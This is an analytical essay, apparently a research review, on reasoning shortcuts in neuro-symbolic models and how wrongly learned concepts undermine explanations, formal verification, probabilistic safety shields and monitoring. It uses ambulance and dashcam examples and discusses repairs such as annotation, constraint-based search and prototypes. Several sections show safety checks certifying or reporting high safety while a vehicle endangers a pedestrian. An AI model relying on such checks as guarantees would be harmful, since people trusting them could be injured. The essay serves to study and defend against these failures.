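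On the training task, correcting such a model's concepts by hand can never improve its labels, because they are already right. Correcting only some of the concepts either leaves a label unchanged or makes it wrong, and correcting all of them restores the right label. The harm therefore depends on how thorough people are. They may well correct both concepts when there are only two, but with 21 they will probably correct only the one that looks odd.

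Correcting the concept to "no red light" at run time sends the car forward, but the same correction is useful as training data. If developers annotate the image with "no red light" and keep the label "stop", the two-concept rule leaves a pedestrian as the only possible reason to stop, so training pushes the network towards the right concept.

According to *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, shortcuts impair uses such as understanding, hand correction and debugging. The calculated examples above show how this can happen, but they don't measure how often people make such corrections.

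### How people react to wrong concepts

Two user studies by Bogani and colleagues, with 705 participants in total, provide indirect evidence. In one, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model was right about eight of the ten, and its six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". Participants without help were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw its concepts were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three groups with help were not statistically significant.

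The concepts did help participants when the model was wrong about an email. Those who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. Participants who could change concepts did so mainly where the model had detected them incorrectly. Across both studies, the benefits depended on whether people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively used the corrections.

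These results are encouraging for ordinary recognition errors, where a user who notices a strange concept can suspect that the answer is wrong too. With a shortcut, the strange concept comes with a right answer, so an equally alert user might reject a necessary stop. Bogani and colleagues found signs that inaccurate concepts reduce trust in a model, which would make such rejections more likely. However, they trained their concept detectors on annotated concepts, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a model that systematically confuses two of them.

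Other users may not look closely enough to be alarmed. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts who did not correct any concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. They must therefore have accepted at least 11 of every 30 wrong answers. Experts who made corrections were more accurate, but the study found that among lay people, corrections could also lead to too much trust.

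*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agree with a language model's answer are less likely to notice flaws in its written reasoning. If this carries over to concepts, shortcuts would be especially hard to notice, because the answer is right and readers have little reason to check.

A wrong concept could make people distrust a right answer, or it could go unnoticed. A direct test would show participants right answers with systematically swapped concepts, and compare those who can see the image with those who can see only the log.

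### An explanation that exposed the fault

A drug-discovery study shows that explanations can also reveal when a model is right for the wrong reasons. In *MARS*, DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) set out to predict how a drug produces its effect in the body, using a network of 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes. An explanation is a path through this network. For example, cortisone acetate increases the activity of a receptor protein, which interacts with a second protein that takes part in inflammation. Logical rules describe which kinds of path make biological sense, and the model learns how much weight to give each rule.

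DeLong and colleagues found that MARS and similar models often predicted the right effect for a poor reason. The predictions depended much more on how many connections a protein or process had than on the biological rules. A well-connected protein is easy to reach from almost anywhere, so a path through it can lead to the right answer without describing what the drug does. The researchers noticed this because they could compare the model's interpretable features with what is known about the drugs.

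The study also used a scrambled copy of the network, in which every protein keeps its number of connections but gets different partners. A model that works equally well on the scrambled copy can't be relying on the real biology. Another version had many links between the best-connected proteins removed. With the bias reduced, MARS performed about as well as the leading models and gave explanations that matched known mechanisms.

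Marconato and colleagues cite this work as a case of reasoning shortcuts, and DeLong and colleagues use the same term. But unlike in the driving example, the concepts were not wrongly grounded. The protein names in the network come from a database, so the model doesn't have to recognise proteins in images. The fault was in the choice of path, which is closer to an ordinary spurious correlation. The study is therefore good evidence that right predictions can come with bad explanations, but weak evidence about misnamed concepts.

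A reader needs knowledge of the subject to catch such a fault. DeLong and colleagues had expert knowledge and a database of known mechanisms, although the database covered only 48 of the 1,622 links between drugs and processes, about 3%. They warn that people may overlook shortcuts more easily when neuro-symbolic methods have a reputation for being trustworthy.

### A valid proof about an unsafe vehicle

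Formal verification goes further than testing because it aims to prove that a network has a property for every input in some range. Engineers translate the network and the property into logical formulas, and a program called a solver searches for an input that violates the property. If no such input exists, the property holds; otherwise, the solver can return one as a counterexample.

This works well for properties that engineers can express in terms of pixels, such as "a small change in brightness doesn't change the answer". But nobody can write down in pixels what every possible stop sign looks like. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed letting a trained network supply the meaning of such words. If g is a network that detects stop signs and f is the network that drives the car, the property becomes

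if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x.

The network g is called a specification network. The solver treats f and g as parts of one large formula, so existing verification software needs only modest changes.

The simplest way to certify a neuro-symbolic predictor would be to state the property in terms of the predictor's own concepts. Suppose an ambulance must stop if there is a pedestrian, or if there is a red light and no emergency. To prove that it always stops for pedestrians, a solver looks for an image where the "pedestrian" output is on and the action is "go". The rules require "stop" whenever that output is on, so no such image exists and the proof is valid.

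Now a person crosses the road at a green light during an emergency. The extractor has the shortcut from the log example, so it reports a red light and no pedestrian. The rules allow the ambulance to pass red lights in an emergency, so it drives at the person. The proof still holds because it covers only images for which the output "pedestrian" is on. It uses no information about the extractor, so it would be just as valid if the network's weights were random.

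### Errors in the vehicle and errors in the specification

A separate specification network can catch this kind of fault, provided that its own concepts are right. Take two ambulances on an emergency call, one that brakes for pedestrians and drives through red lights, and another that does the opposite. Engineers check each of them against the property "if the specification network detects a pedestrian, the vehicle brakes", using a correct specification network or one that has learned "pedestrian" and "red light" the wrong way round:

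| What the vehicle brakes for | What the specification network calls a pedestrian | Outcome | Verdict on the vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pedestrians | pedestrians | proof | correct |
| red lights | pedestrians | counterexample showing a pedestrian | correct |
| pedestrians | red lights | counterexample showing a red light | safe vehicle fails |
| red lights | red lights | proof | unsafe vehicle passes |

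When the safe vehicle fails the check, the engineers get an image as a counterexample. They can see that it shows a red light and no pedestrian, and may realise that the specification is wrong. When the unsafe vehicle passes, they get no counterexample that could make them suspicious.

The dangerous case arises only when the vehicle and the specification have matching errors. Xie and colleagues anticipate this and recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. This is good advice against errors from a particular data set, but it is weaker against reasoning shortcuts. These come chiefly from the rules, so two networks trained on different images can still learn the same shortcut.

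Suppose the labels leave only two possibilities, the correct concepts and the swapped ones, and training is equally likely to produce either. Two networks trained separately will agree half the time, and when they agree, they are as likely to be both wrong as both right. An engineer who sees them agree therefore still has a 50% chance of having the wrong concepts, the same as with one network. Training more networks on the same kind of label would not resolve the ambiguity, but annotating pedestrians would.

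Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators could provide specification networks as references. This would make certificates easier to compare and give the regulator a reason to test the concepts thoroughly. But an undetected error in such a network would affect every product certified with it.

### What the published checks establish

Xie and colleagues tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property they checked was that if an image belongs to a certain class, the network predicts that class. The solver proved this for all the traffic-sign networks and none of the digit networks. However, a separate specification network, rather than the true label, determined which class an image belonged to, so the proofs show only that one network agrees with another. The property would hold even if the specification network never detected its class,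 because no image could then violate it. Xie and colleagues attribute the success on traffic signs to the images' low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, applied a faster method to dashcam footage. One network detects red lights and cars stopped in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The safety rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The system computes the probability that the rule holds:

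P(rule holds) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front)).

An image counts as robust if this probability stays above 0.5 for every small change to the pixels.

The formula depends on the road only through the detector's probabilities. Suppose there is a car in front, but the detector gives it a probability of 0.01 and also gives 0.01 for a red light, while the other network accelerates with probability 0.99. The system then assigns a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, to the car obeying the rule, even as it accelerates towards the vehicle in front. If small changes to the pixels barely affect the networks' outputs, the image also counts as robust.

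Manginas and colleagues trained both networks on annotated examples, and the detector reached an accuracy of 97.2%, so their experiment isn't a case of a reasoning shortcut. The guarantees were also narrow. The method could certify 82.6% of the test images when each pixel value changed by at most 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest of these changes is only about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. (The method simplifies the calculation to save time, so a failure to certify an image doesn't prove that the network would fail on it.)

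Wrong concepts affect a formal check only when the property being checked refers to a concept. A property that concerns only the label, for example that small changes to two digit images never change their sum, means the same thing whatever the model calls the digits. Marconato and colleagues argue that when a property does refer to a concept, incorrect concepts change what the verified property means. This follows directly from how such checks work, but neither Xie and colleagues nor Manginas and colleagues tested it on a network with a known shortcut.

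### Shields that look for the wrong thing

Engineers can also check a system's actions while it is running. A shield stands between the part that chooses actions and the part that carries them out, and prevents actions that break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduced a version for uncertain information, intended for agents that learn by trial and error. Neural networks can supply the basic facts, such as the probability of an obstacle ahead, and a logic program computes how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then changes the probability of each action a in situation s:

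new probability of a = P(safe | s, a) × old probability of a ÷ P(safe | s),

where P(safe | s) is the sum of P(safe | s, a) × old probability over all actions. The shield completely rules out an action whose probability of being safe is zero, and otherwise makes risky actions less likely.

Suppose an ambulance on an emergency call would accelerate with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1. A person is standing in front of it. Its shield treats accelerating as unsafe if there is a pedestrian and braking as always safe, and it ignores red lights because of the emergency. A good detector and one that reports the person as a red light lead to very different results:

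| | Good detector | Detector with shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "pedestrian" | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| P(safe) for accelerating | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| P(safe) before the shield acts | 0.145 | 0.982 |
| Probability of accelerating after the shield acts | 0.31 | 0.90 |

When the concept is wrong, the shield barely changes the agent's behaviour. Anyone monitoring the safety probability also sees 98%, even though the ambulance is about to hit someone.

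A later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), defines this probability relative to the encoded safety rules and a description of the situation. Neural networks may supply the facts in that description. The definition is sound, but the probability can be no more reliable than the description.

Guarantees about learning with a shield have a similar limit. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that one shielded learning method reaches a stable solution if the sensor information is perfect. The proof seems to need "perfect" to mean only that the sensors give definite facts in each situation, so that every action is either safe or unsafe. A detector that always reports pedestrians as red lights would meet that requirement. The method would still reach a stable solution, but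 that solution would be safe only if judged by the detector's wrong reports.

The ambulance calculation shows how a shortcut would weaken a shield, but not how often this happens in systems in use. The risk is lower if developers train the shield's detector on annotated obstacles, and higher if they take the detector from a model that learned only from labels or train it through the shield itself. The 2023 method allows training through the shield because training signals can pass through its logic program.

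### What separate validation has to cover

Explanations, proofs and shields can still find mistakes in the rules and in the network that chooses the actions, but they are reliable only to the extent that the concepts are. It is therefore reasonable to validate the concept extractor separately, against images that people have annotated. If a proof shows that the vehicle stops whenever the extractor detects a pedestrian, the vehicle can fail to stop for a pedestrian only when the extractor misses them, so its failure rate is at most the extractor's miss rate. For the ambulance with the shortcut, the miss rate is 100%, so the proof gives no protection.

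This bound shows why average accuracy is not enough. Validation has to measure errors separately for each concept in the property, focusing on whichever kind is dangerous, missed or false detections. For the ambulance, missing a pedestrian or reporting a nonexistent emergency is dangerous, while reporting a nonexistent pedestrian only causes a needless stop. The detector's 97.2% accuracy in the dashcam study doesn't show how many of its errors were missed red lights.

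The test set also needs enough images of each concept without the others that usually accompany it. If 80% of the pedestrians in the test set cross while the car has a red light, a detector that responds only to red lights will appear to find 80% of the pedestrians, but it will find none of those who cross while the car has a green light. The images should come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

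Formal proofs pose a further difficulty because a solver may consider every possible arrangement of pixels, including many that no camera would produce. Annotated photographs can't show whether a concept is right on those. Xie and colleagues found that counterexamples were often random noise when the inputs were unrestricted. They suggest using another network to limit the check to images that resemble the data. This makes the counterexamples more meaningful but can also exclude unusual scenes, such as those with a combination of concepts that was rare in training. A more modest option is to start from an annotated photograph on which the concepts are right and prove that they stay the same under small changes. This ties the guarantee to a real scene, though the dashcam results suggest that the changes may have to be very small.

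If users can correct concepts, validators should also test the effect of those corrections. On annotated images, they can set one concept at a time to its true value and count how often this turns a correct action into a wrong one. The results apply only to the version of the extractor tested, because further training can change the concepts without affecting the labels. A certificate based on one version may therefore not hold for the next, even if the rules and the accuracy are the same.

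## Testing and repairing concepts before reuse

An engineer who wants to pair a trained extractor with new rules usually knows the old rules, the new rules and roughly which combinations of concepts occurred in training. She can use this to work out, before looking at any images, which wrong concept maps could have survived training and which of them would cause errors on the new task. Next she can compare the extractor's concepts with a small annotated sample, and then test the extractor on combinations that were missing from training. Each step takes more work than the one before and catches faults that the earlier steps miss.

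### Trying the surviving maps on the new rules

For the first check, the engineer lists every map that gives the correct labels on the old task and applies the new rules to each. If all of them give correct answers on the new support, reuse is safe regardless of which map the model learned. If some fail, she knows which concepts to examine.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, includes an example small enough to work through by hand. A network reads images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 one at a time, and the training data contain only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. We can write a map by listing how it reads images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, so the correct map is (0, 1, 2, 3).

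Eight maps get both sums right and use each digit once. Four of them swap 0 with 3, 1 with 2, both pairs or neither: (0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0). The other four assign 0 and 3 the values 1 and 2, in either order, and assign 1 and 2 the values 0 and 3: (1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1). A network can also assign two different digits the same value, as in (0, 0, 3, 3). Including such maps, 16 get both sums right, because the network can assign 0 and 1 any of four values each, and the sums then fix the values of 3 and 2.

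Takemura, Inoue and Nishino count maps but don't try them on another task. For this example, that takes only a little arithmetic:

| New task | One-to-one maps that work, of 8 | All maps that work, of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are two digits the same? (any pair) | 8 | 8 |
| Multiply 0 × 3 and 1 × 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Add 0 + 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Is the first digit larger? (any pair) | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, all eight maps that merge two digits fail, so someone who considers only one-to-one maps would wrongly conclude that the extractor is safe for comparing digits.

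Larger tasks have too many maps to list, but a solver can search directly for one that fits every old label and gives a wrong answer under the new rules. If none exists, reuse is safe.

This check covers what training could have produced, so it can flag an extractor whose concepts are correct. It can also miss real faults, because it assumes that the extractor fits the old labels perfectly, and many trained models, such as those on SDD-OIA, don't. The check also doesn't test how the extractor handles new images that look different from the old ones.

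### Shortcuts as extra solutions

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat a shortcut as an unintended solution to a constraint problem. The unknowns are the network's readings, and each training label adds a condition, such as "the readings of 0 and 3 add up to 3". A task is free of shortcuts if the intended readings are the only solution. Their program first checks that the intended readings satisfy all the conditions, which catches mistakes in the rules. It then excludes that solution and has a solver look for others.

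A simpler test would be to swap two concepts at a time and check whether the labels stay right. A task passes if no swap keeps them all right. Every task without shortcuts passes, since a swap that kept them right would itself be a shortcut. But Takemura, Inoue and Nishino show that a task with shortcuts can also pass. In their counterexample, three digits count in a circle, with 0 following 2, so each digit after the first must be one more than the digit before it. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this rule, but swapping any two digits in any of them breaks it. A network could therefore misread all three digits without the test detecting it.

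Checking whether the conditions link all the concepts doesn't help either. The circular example has shortcuts even though its conditions link every concept. In MNIST-Half the concepts fall into two unlinked groups, and there is still only one one-to-one solution. It is an open problem which simple properties guarantee a single solution, so for now one has to run the search.

The main theory covers only one-to-one maps. The paper argues that this restriction doesn't matter for deciding whether a task has any shortcuts, but its own results contradict this. On MNIST-Half, the solver finds no one-to-one shortcuts but does find two that merge digits. DeepProbLog models trained on this task got only about 6% of the sums right on new pairs, so searching only for one-to-one shortcuts would have been badly misleading.

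On MNIST-EvenOdd the solver finds 35 shortcuts, as the equations predict. Only one is one-to-one. It adds 5 to every digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 0 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 2. The models that collapsed to three digits in 2023 had instead learned to map several digits to the same one, which a search limited to one-to-one mappings cannot find.

The solver can include merging maps, and the paper reports counts with and without them. Each map still handles one concept value at a time, so it can't describe an extractor whose reading of one bit depends on the other. This is why the solver finds one shortcut for XOR, while an unrestricted extractor has 15.

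### Comparing concepts with a small annotated sample

The engineer can also use the list of possible maps to choose which images to annotate. In the four-digit example, she can first show the network some images of 0. If it reads them as 0, the only one-to-one maps left are (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3). She can distinguish these with images of 1, so she needs images of only two digits to learn how the network reads all four.

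Takemura, Inoue and Nishino give general bounds for such questions. They imagine a learner that doesn't know the intended map and asks a person for the correct concept, one at a time. The arithmetic is the same when an engineer knows the correct concepts and wants to find out which map a network has learned. If there are k shortcuts and r possible concept values, each answer has at most r outcomes, so q questions can separate at most r^q maps. The number of questions needed is therefore at least

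log(k + 1) / log r, rounded up.

For eight maps and four digits this gives 2. At worst, one has to ask about every concept on which the maps disagree, which here is all four. A good strategy is to ask next about the concept to which the remaining maps assign the most distinct meanings.

In practice, testing a concept takes more than one image, because networks also make occasional mistakes on individual images. A few images are enough to show that a network reads every 0 as a 5, but bounding its error rate takes more. If it reads 59 randomly chosen images of a concept correctly, we can be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 5% of such images, since a network with a 5% error rate would read all 59 correctly with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 0.05.

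Testing rare concepts by random sampling takes many frames. According to the counts in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the rarest of the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA is marked in 100 of about 16,080 training frames, so a random sample would need roughly 9,500 frames to include 59 examples of it.

The annotations can also mean something different from what the concept's name suggests. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia) compares two BDD-OIA frames in which pedestrians are crossing the street. The annotators marked a pedestrian in the frame where pedestrians are the only reason to stop, but not in the frame that also has a red light. The concept named "person" therefore means something like "a person is the reason for stopping". An extractor that matched these annotations perfectly would report no pedestrian in the frame with the red light, so it could fail in an ambulance that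 is allowed to pass red lights. Before using existing annotations as a test, an engineer should check what the annotators were asked to mark.

### Testing combinations that were missing from training

A sample from the old data can't show how the extractor behaves on new combinations. This matters most for a network that processes a whole scene at once, since a network that processes one digit at a time classifies a 4 the same way whatever is next to it.

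With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are about two million combinations, too many to test, but the rules help narrow them down. A shortcut can confuse two combinations without raising the training loss only if the old rules gave them the same label, and the confusion matters only if the new rules give them different labels. "Red light only" and "pedestrian only" both meant "stop" under the ordinary traffic rules but have different labels in an emergency, so an engineer preparing the ambulance should test these two first.

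She should check the predicted concepts as well as the answers, because errors can cancel out in new combinations too, as they do for 0 + 8 in the even-digit example. Generators like those in rsbench can produce the images she needs. With real footage, she has to find or stage the scenes, and any combination she doesn't think of remains untested.

### Renaming the outputs

Some wrong concepts are easy to repair. If the sample shows that the network consistently predicts a different wrong concept for each true one, the engineer can correct its outputs with a lookup table. For the one-to-one shortcut on MNIST-EvenOdd, adding 5 again to each predicted digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum gives the right digit. This repair requires no retraining and no data beyond the sample.

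A renaming table cannot separate digits that a model has merged, for example by reading both 0 and 6 as 3. Renaming would usually not be enough on MNIST-EvenOdd, where 34 of the 35 shortcuts merge some digits.

### Adding constraints until one map remains

When renaming fails, the developers have to add information and retrain the model. They can train on several tasks at once, if they have suitable labels, or annotate concepts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino offer a procedure for choosing which concepts to annotate. It finds a shortcut, picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, and adds a condition that fixes ("pins") this concept to its intended value. It repeats these steps until no shortcut remains.

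In the four-digit example, suppose the solver first finds (0, 2, 1, 3). Pinning 1 to its correct reading also fixes 2, and leaves (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). Pinning 0 removes the second of these. (The paper's introduction says that the first pin leaves four maps, but the worked example in its appendix correctly lists two.)

The procedure is greedy, so it may use more pins than necessary. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard when each annotation can settle several concepts at once, as an annotated photograph does.

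Takemura, Inoue and Nishino applied their programs to eight tasks from rsbench. The solver stopped counting at 10,000 maps:

| Task | Concepts or values to read | Shortcuts, merging allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Pins added by the greedy repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
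| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

The digit tasks need only one or two pins, but BDD-OIA needs 21 for its 21 concepts, so the analysis saves no annotation work there. The count of 21 may be too high, because the researchers described the task with only eight hand-made examples. The real data set contains more combinations, and extra examples can remove shortcuts but not add them.

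The repair did not finish within 100 rounds on either CLE4EVR or SDD-OIA. Eight rounds should be enough for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA, because every shortcut the solver finds must respect the existing pins, so each round pins a new concept. The paper attributes the SDD-OIA failure to each pin removing too few maps, but that doesn't explain how the repair could take more than 21 rounds. The program used in the experiments may have differed from the published procedure.

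A pin is also only a theoretical condition. To make a network read 4 correctly, developers have to train it on annotated images of 4. The 2023 experiment with the digits 4 and 9 showed that this training may fail even when the equations imply that it should work. The constraint-based study trained no networks, so it did not test whether pins improve concepts on the original task or performance under new rules.

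### A warning instead of a repair

BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, shows which concepts are ambiguous without resolving the ambiguity. Developers train several models on the same labels and rules, rewarding each new model for predicting different concepts from the earlier ones, and then average the predictions. The models can't disagree about a concept that the rules determine without getting labels wrong, but they can interpret a concept differently when the rules leave it open, which makes the average uncertain.

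XOR shows what such a warning offers when the rules change. Suppose one model has learned the correct bits and another the flip, which inverts both. For an image of 00, the models predict 00 and 11. Both give the XOR label 0, so the combined answer is certain and right. If the new rule is AND, the first model answers 0 and the second 1, so the average is 50%. The warning appears without any new training, and only where the new rule depends on the ambiguity. (For this to work, each model has to apply the rule before the averaging. If one averaged each bit first and treated the bits as independent, even the old XOR answer would become a coin toss.)

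But the warning depends on which models are in the group. Here is the probability that two different pairs of models assign to the AND answer 1, where "collapse" is the map from the XOR table that never predicts a 1 for the first bit:

| True bits | Right answer | Correct model and flip | Flip and collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 01 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
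| 11 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

The first pair has low confidence exactly where the flip fails. The second pair has high confidence on 11 but gets it wrong, because both models map it to 00. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to stop and annotate, but the concepts can still be wrong when confidence is high.

BEARS is meant to improve calibration on the original task, not the concepts themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia say it informs users about shortcuts and helps them choose useful examples to annotate. It requires several rounds of training in addition to the annotation.

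Van Krieken and colleagues tested the method on new digit pairs, where it hardly changed DeepProbLog's accuracy on MNIST-Half. The rule was still addition, so the result doesn't show how well the warnings would work under a different operation.

### Tying concepts to labelled examples

The prototypes in *Right for the Right Reasons* are meant to repair the concepts with very few annotations. The prototype of a concept is the average position of its labelled images in the network's learned space. For a new image at the point z, the probability of concept c is

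exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) ÷ the sum of exp(−‖z − p_d‖²) over all competing concepts d,

where p_c is the prototype of c. If a digit has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype of 3 and 4 from the prototype of 5, and all the others are far away, the network reads it as a 3 with a probability of about 95%.

Prototypes change what the network learns from unlabelled images. When an answer breaks the rules, an ordinary network can switch to any concept that satisfies them. With prototypes, the size of the correction for each concept depends on how much the image already resembles that concept's examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia calculate these corrections for an image of a dog. In an ordinary network trained with the Semantic Loss, the corrections for "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" are all about 1.0. With prototypes, they are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005. Training therefore does little to move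 the dog image towards "shark", even if the rules allow it.

In theory, one labelled image per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence. The proof assumes that all images of the same concept lie closest to the same prototype, and that different concepts never share one. It also assumes that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. The prototype assumption matters most, because it prevents different concepts from being merged and lets the label on one pedestrian apply to all pedestrians. It is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for people seen at night, from behind or half hidden by a van.

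On MNIST-EvenOdd, ten labelled images raised concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96 for DeepProbLog and from 0.04 to 0.98 for the Semantic Loss. Using the same images and altered copies of them to pretrain ordinary extractors gave scores of only 0.55 and 0.42. On Kand-Logic, nine labelled shapes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.25 to 0.94, but it fell to 0.65 when one concept value had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none. Developers should therefore label at least one example of every concept value the new rules mention.

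These are results for the original tasks. The description of MNIST-EvenOdd mentions unfamiliar digit pairs at test time, but the scores seem to be for familiar pairs, since the Semantic Loss without prototypes classified 8% of the digits correctly and still got 99% of the sums right. The experiments didn't test a new operation either, though a simple calculation gives good reason to expect successful reuse. If 97% of the digits are right, as they were for DeepProbLog with prototypes, and the errors are independent, any operation on two digits should be right at least 94% of the time.

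The results for real traffic are much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames of BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts, which takes 2,646 yes-or-no judgements for less than 1% of the training frames. They also gave the same annotations to an ordinary DeepProbLog model as an extra training term:

| DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Label F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
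| With annotations as a training term | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With prototypes | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Collapse fell by more than half, so the model now distinguishes many more situations. The gain in concept F1 is less certain, because the standard deviation between runs (0.15) was about as large as the average (0.16). An F1 of 0.16 is also far too low for an ambulance or any other new use. The label score dropped by 20 points. Concept supervision also lowered it on the same data in 2023, but by less.

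The prototypes did have one clear advantage on this task. As the researchers added more frames without concept annotations, the ordinary model's concepts got much worse, while the prototype model's stayed about the same. This matters to developers who annotate a few frames and then continue training on a large amount of data that has only action labels. Like the replayed concepts in COOL, the prototypes let the annotations keep influencing the model during later training. Nobody has tested the repaired model under changed traffic rules.
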